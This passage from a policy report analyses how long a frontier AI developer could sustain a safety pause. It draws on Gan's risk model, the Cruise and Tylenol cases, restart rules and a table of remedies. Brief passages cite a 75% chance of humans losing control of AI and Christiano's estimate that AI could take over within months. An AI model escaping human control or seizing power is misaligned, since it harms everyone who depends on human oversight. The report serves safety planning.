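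A company that insists on staying in front can therefore pause for one to three months. One that accepts falling behind can last roughly four to eight months in a training-only pause, where the limit is staff leaving, and a little less in a full halt, where customers may leave before staff do. Only a much poorer company would run out of cash first.

These estimates are upper limits because one loss can lead to another. A company that loses its lead also loses customers, and losing customers makes staff harder to keep. A company that sees two warning signs at once should expect to have less time than either estimate gives.

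### What the time buys

How long a company should pause is a separate question from how long it can, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is one of the few formal treatments of it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. If the developer in the model goes at full speed, humans have a 75% chance of losing control of AI, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project example.

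The value of pausing for a month is

m × A − w

where A is the total danger still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the danger of running the present model for that month. Danger here means cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At the start of the period, A is 1.386. If the company moves its research computing to safety, m is about 0.186, while w is only about 0.002. So a month of pausing removes about 0.26 of the 1.386.

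Gan finds that a twelve-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Putting shorter pauses into the same formula gives 55% for three months and 72% for two weeks. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, a three-month pause lowers the probability to about 65%.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured it, and other forecasters put the starting risk far below 75%. The model also has no active rival, only a twelve-month limit on any delay, so the percentages leave out the danger from other companies' models. The overall pattern is more useful than the percentages. A two-week pause is long enough to fix a security hole but too short to learn much about making AI safe, and most of the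 benefit of a long pause comes after the one to three months that a lone company's lead allows.

In the main case of Gan's model, the best time to use a short lead for a pause is the very beginning, because what the company learns then protects every later model. The AI Futures Project instead thinks time is most valuable late in the period, when smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's model, waiting is better only if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve and early lessons also go out of date. Even then, starting the twelve-month pause at the best later date, about nine months in, lowers the final risk by only three points more than starting at once. Starting after about 16 months makes things worse, because the model already running is dangerous and little of the danger is still to come. A company that saves its lead for an emergency could easily wait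 too long.

### Cruise, 2023 to 2024

No frontier company has paused for months, so the closest checks on these estimates come from other industries. Like an AI developer, the robotaxi company Cruise had expensive engineers, large losses, employees paid partly in shares and a strong rival.

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and two days later the company stopped its driverless cars nationwide. In mid-November, Cruise suspended its regular programme for employees to sell shares. Employees protested, and within days the company promised a replacement. Its chief executive resigned on November 19. On December 14, seven weeks into the halt, Cruise laid off about 900 people, or 24% of its workforce. It also cut the internal value of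 its shares by about half.

Cruise put cars back on the road in Phoenix with human drivers in the spring of 2024, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. On December 10, 2024, less than 14 months after the halt began, its owner, General Motors, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. By then Cruise's rival Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

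The Cruise case suggests that staff may hold out for less than the estimated four to eight months. Cruise lost its chief executive in under four weeks and a quarter of its staff in seven weeks, although it chose to dismiss most of those employees. The end of share sales set off the anger in November, and a company can avoid this by arranging sales before a pause. The case also shows that recovering from a halt can take far longer than the halt itself, and that rivals take advantage of that time.

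Other parts of Cruise's story apply less well to AI developers. Cruise did not choose to stop, since California had already suspended its permits. Regulators also accused it of withholding the worst part of the accident from them. It had almost no revenue and lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so it depended on a single owner, which could decide alone to end the business. Anthropic has its own money and OpenAI has many backers, but a small AI developer with one large funder would be in much the same position as Cruise.

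### Tylenol, 1982

Johnson & Johnson's withdrawal of Tylenol is a more hopeful example when it comes to customers. Starting on September 29, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned with cyanide. On October 5 the company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost roughly $100 million, or about 2% of its yearly sales. Tylenol's share of the non-prescription painkiller market fell from about 35% to about 8%.

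The capsules began returning to stores in November in triple-sealed packages, supported by discount coupons and a large sales effort. The brand had lost more than three quarters of its market share, but within a year it had won most of that back and held around 30% of the market.

That supports the view that customers who can easily leave can also easily return, if they understand what went wrong and can see that it was fixed. A company that pauses over a security flaw could publish what it fixed and have outsiders test it. A company that pauses because it doesn't fully understand its model has no comparable fix to show.

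The main difference is that Tylenol's competitors did not improve between September and November, whereas an AI model that returns after a year faces much stronger ones. Johnson & Johnson also had income from many other products, and the public blamed the poisoner more than the company. The 30% is best read as what a company can recover after a short halt when its product has not aged.

### A fixed date or an evidence test

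A company that pauses until a fixed date can estimate the cost in advance. On the assumptions above, a full three-month halt would use about $9 billion of cash. A fixed date also helps the company keep staff and investors for longer, but it gives no assurance about safety.

If the company instead uses an evidence test, it restarts only when named results are in. This gives it control over the danger, but not over how long the pause lasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants something close to this. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If a single company paused on those terms, the pause could outlast every limit on how long it can hold out except its cash.

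A company can keep a promise of both a level of safety and a latest date only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows whether it is. In Gan's example, a developer with a twelve-month limit cannot keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. With a three-month limit, the same formula gives a minimum of 82%. The shorter the lead, the more likely a company that promises both will have to break one.

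A company can make restarting training depend on the evidence and still set a date for the board to account for its decision. It might announce a minimum pause of six weeks, publish its test results then and every four weeks afterwards, and name a day in the third month when the directors must publicly choose whether to restart, restart only the work that has passed, or continue the pause and accept that the company will fall behind. Staff would know when to expect the next update, and nobody could mistake the decision date for a promise to resume.

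A plain fixed end date suits a pause for a repair of known size, such as closing off a research system from the internet, but not a pause over a model's unexplained behaviour, because nobody can say in advance how long an explanation will take.

### Which remedy buys the most time

Most remedies delay a limit that the company would not have reached first, so they do not help it hold out longer. The table shows how several remedies would affect the hypothetical company in a full halt.

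| Remedy | Clock it lengthens | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other American frontier companies pause too | Lead | 1–3 months | About 12 months |
| Slow to half the rivals' pace instead of stopping | Lead | 1–3 months | 2–6 months |
| Release an already finished model during the pause | Customers | 3–4 months | Up to 14 months |
| Sign minimum-spend contracts for a third of revenue | Customers | 3–4 months | 5–6 months |
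| Cut key departures from four times the normal rate to twice | Staff | 7–8 months | 13 months |
| Raise another $50 billion | Cash | 17 months | 21 months |

A joint pause by American developers would extend the time a company can hold out by far the most. The limit would then be the United States' lead over China, rather than one company's lead over another. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about a year if American development stops. A joint pause would also help companies keep customers and staff, since customers would have no better American model to switch to and researchers would have no American rival still training one to join. If one large developer stayed out, much of this benefit would disappear, because the limit would become the pausing companies' lead over that developer. The AI Futures Project thinks that an international agreement could add years and perhaps decades.

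Slowing down is the most useful thing a company can do on its own to make its lead last. If it keeps working at half its rivals' pace, they gain on it only half as fast as they would if it stopped, so the lead lasts twice as long. The danger also keeps growing, though more slowly. OpenAI's August restrictions show how easily such a slowdown can end up having little effect. In the week after the company tightened its rules for Astra, the computing used for Astra-class work fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing. A company that wants to slow down has to limit its total computing, or its researchers will sensibly use the chips for something else.

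If the company is willing to lose its lead, its most valuable asset is a finished, well-tested model that it can release halfway through the pause. That release would raise the limit set by customers from under four months to as many as 14, and keeping staff would become the next concern. Retention payments on fixed dates and a published schedule of reviews would then help more than another $50 billion.
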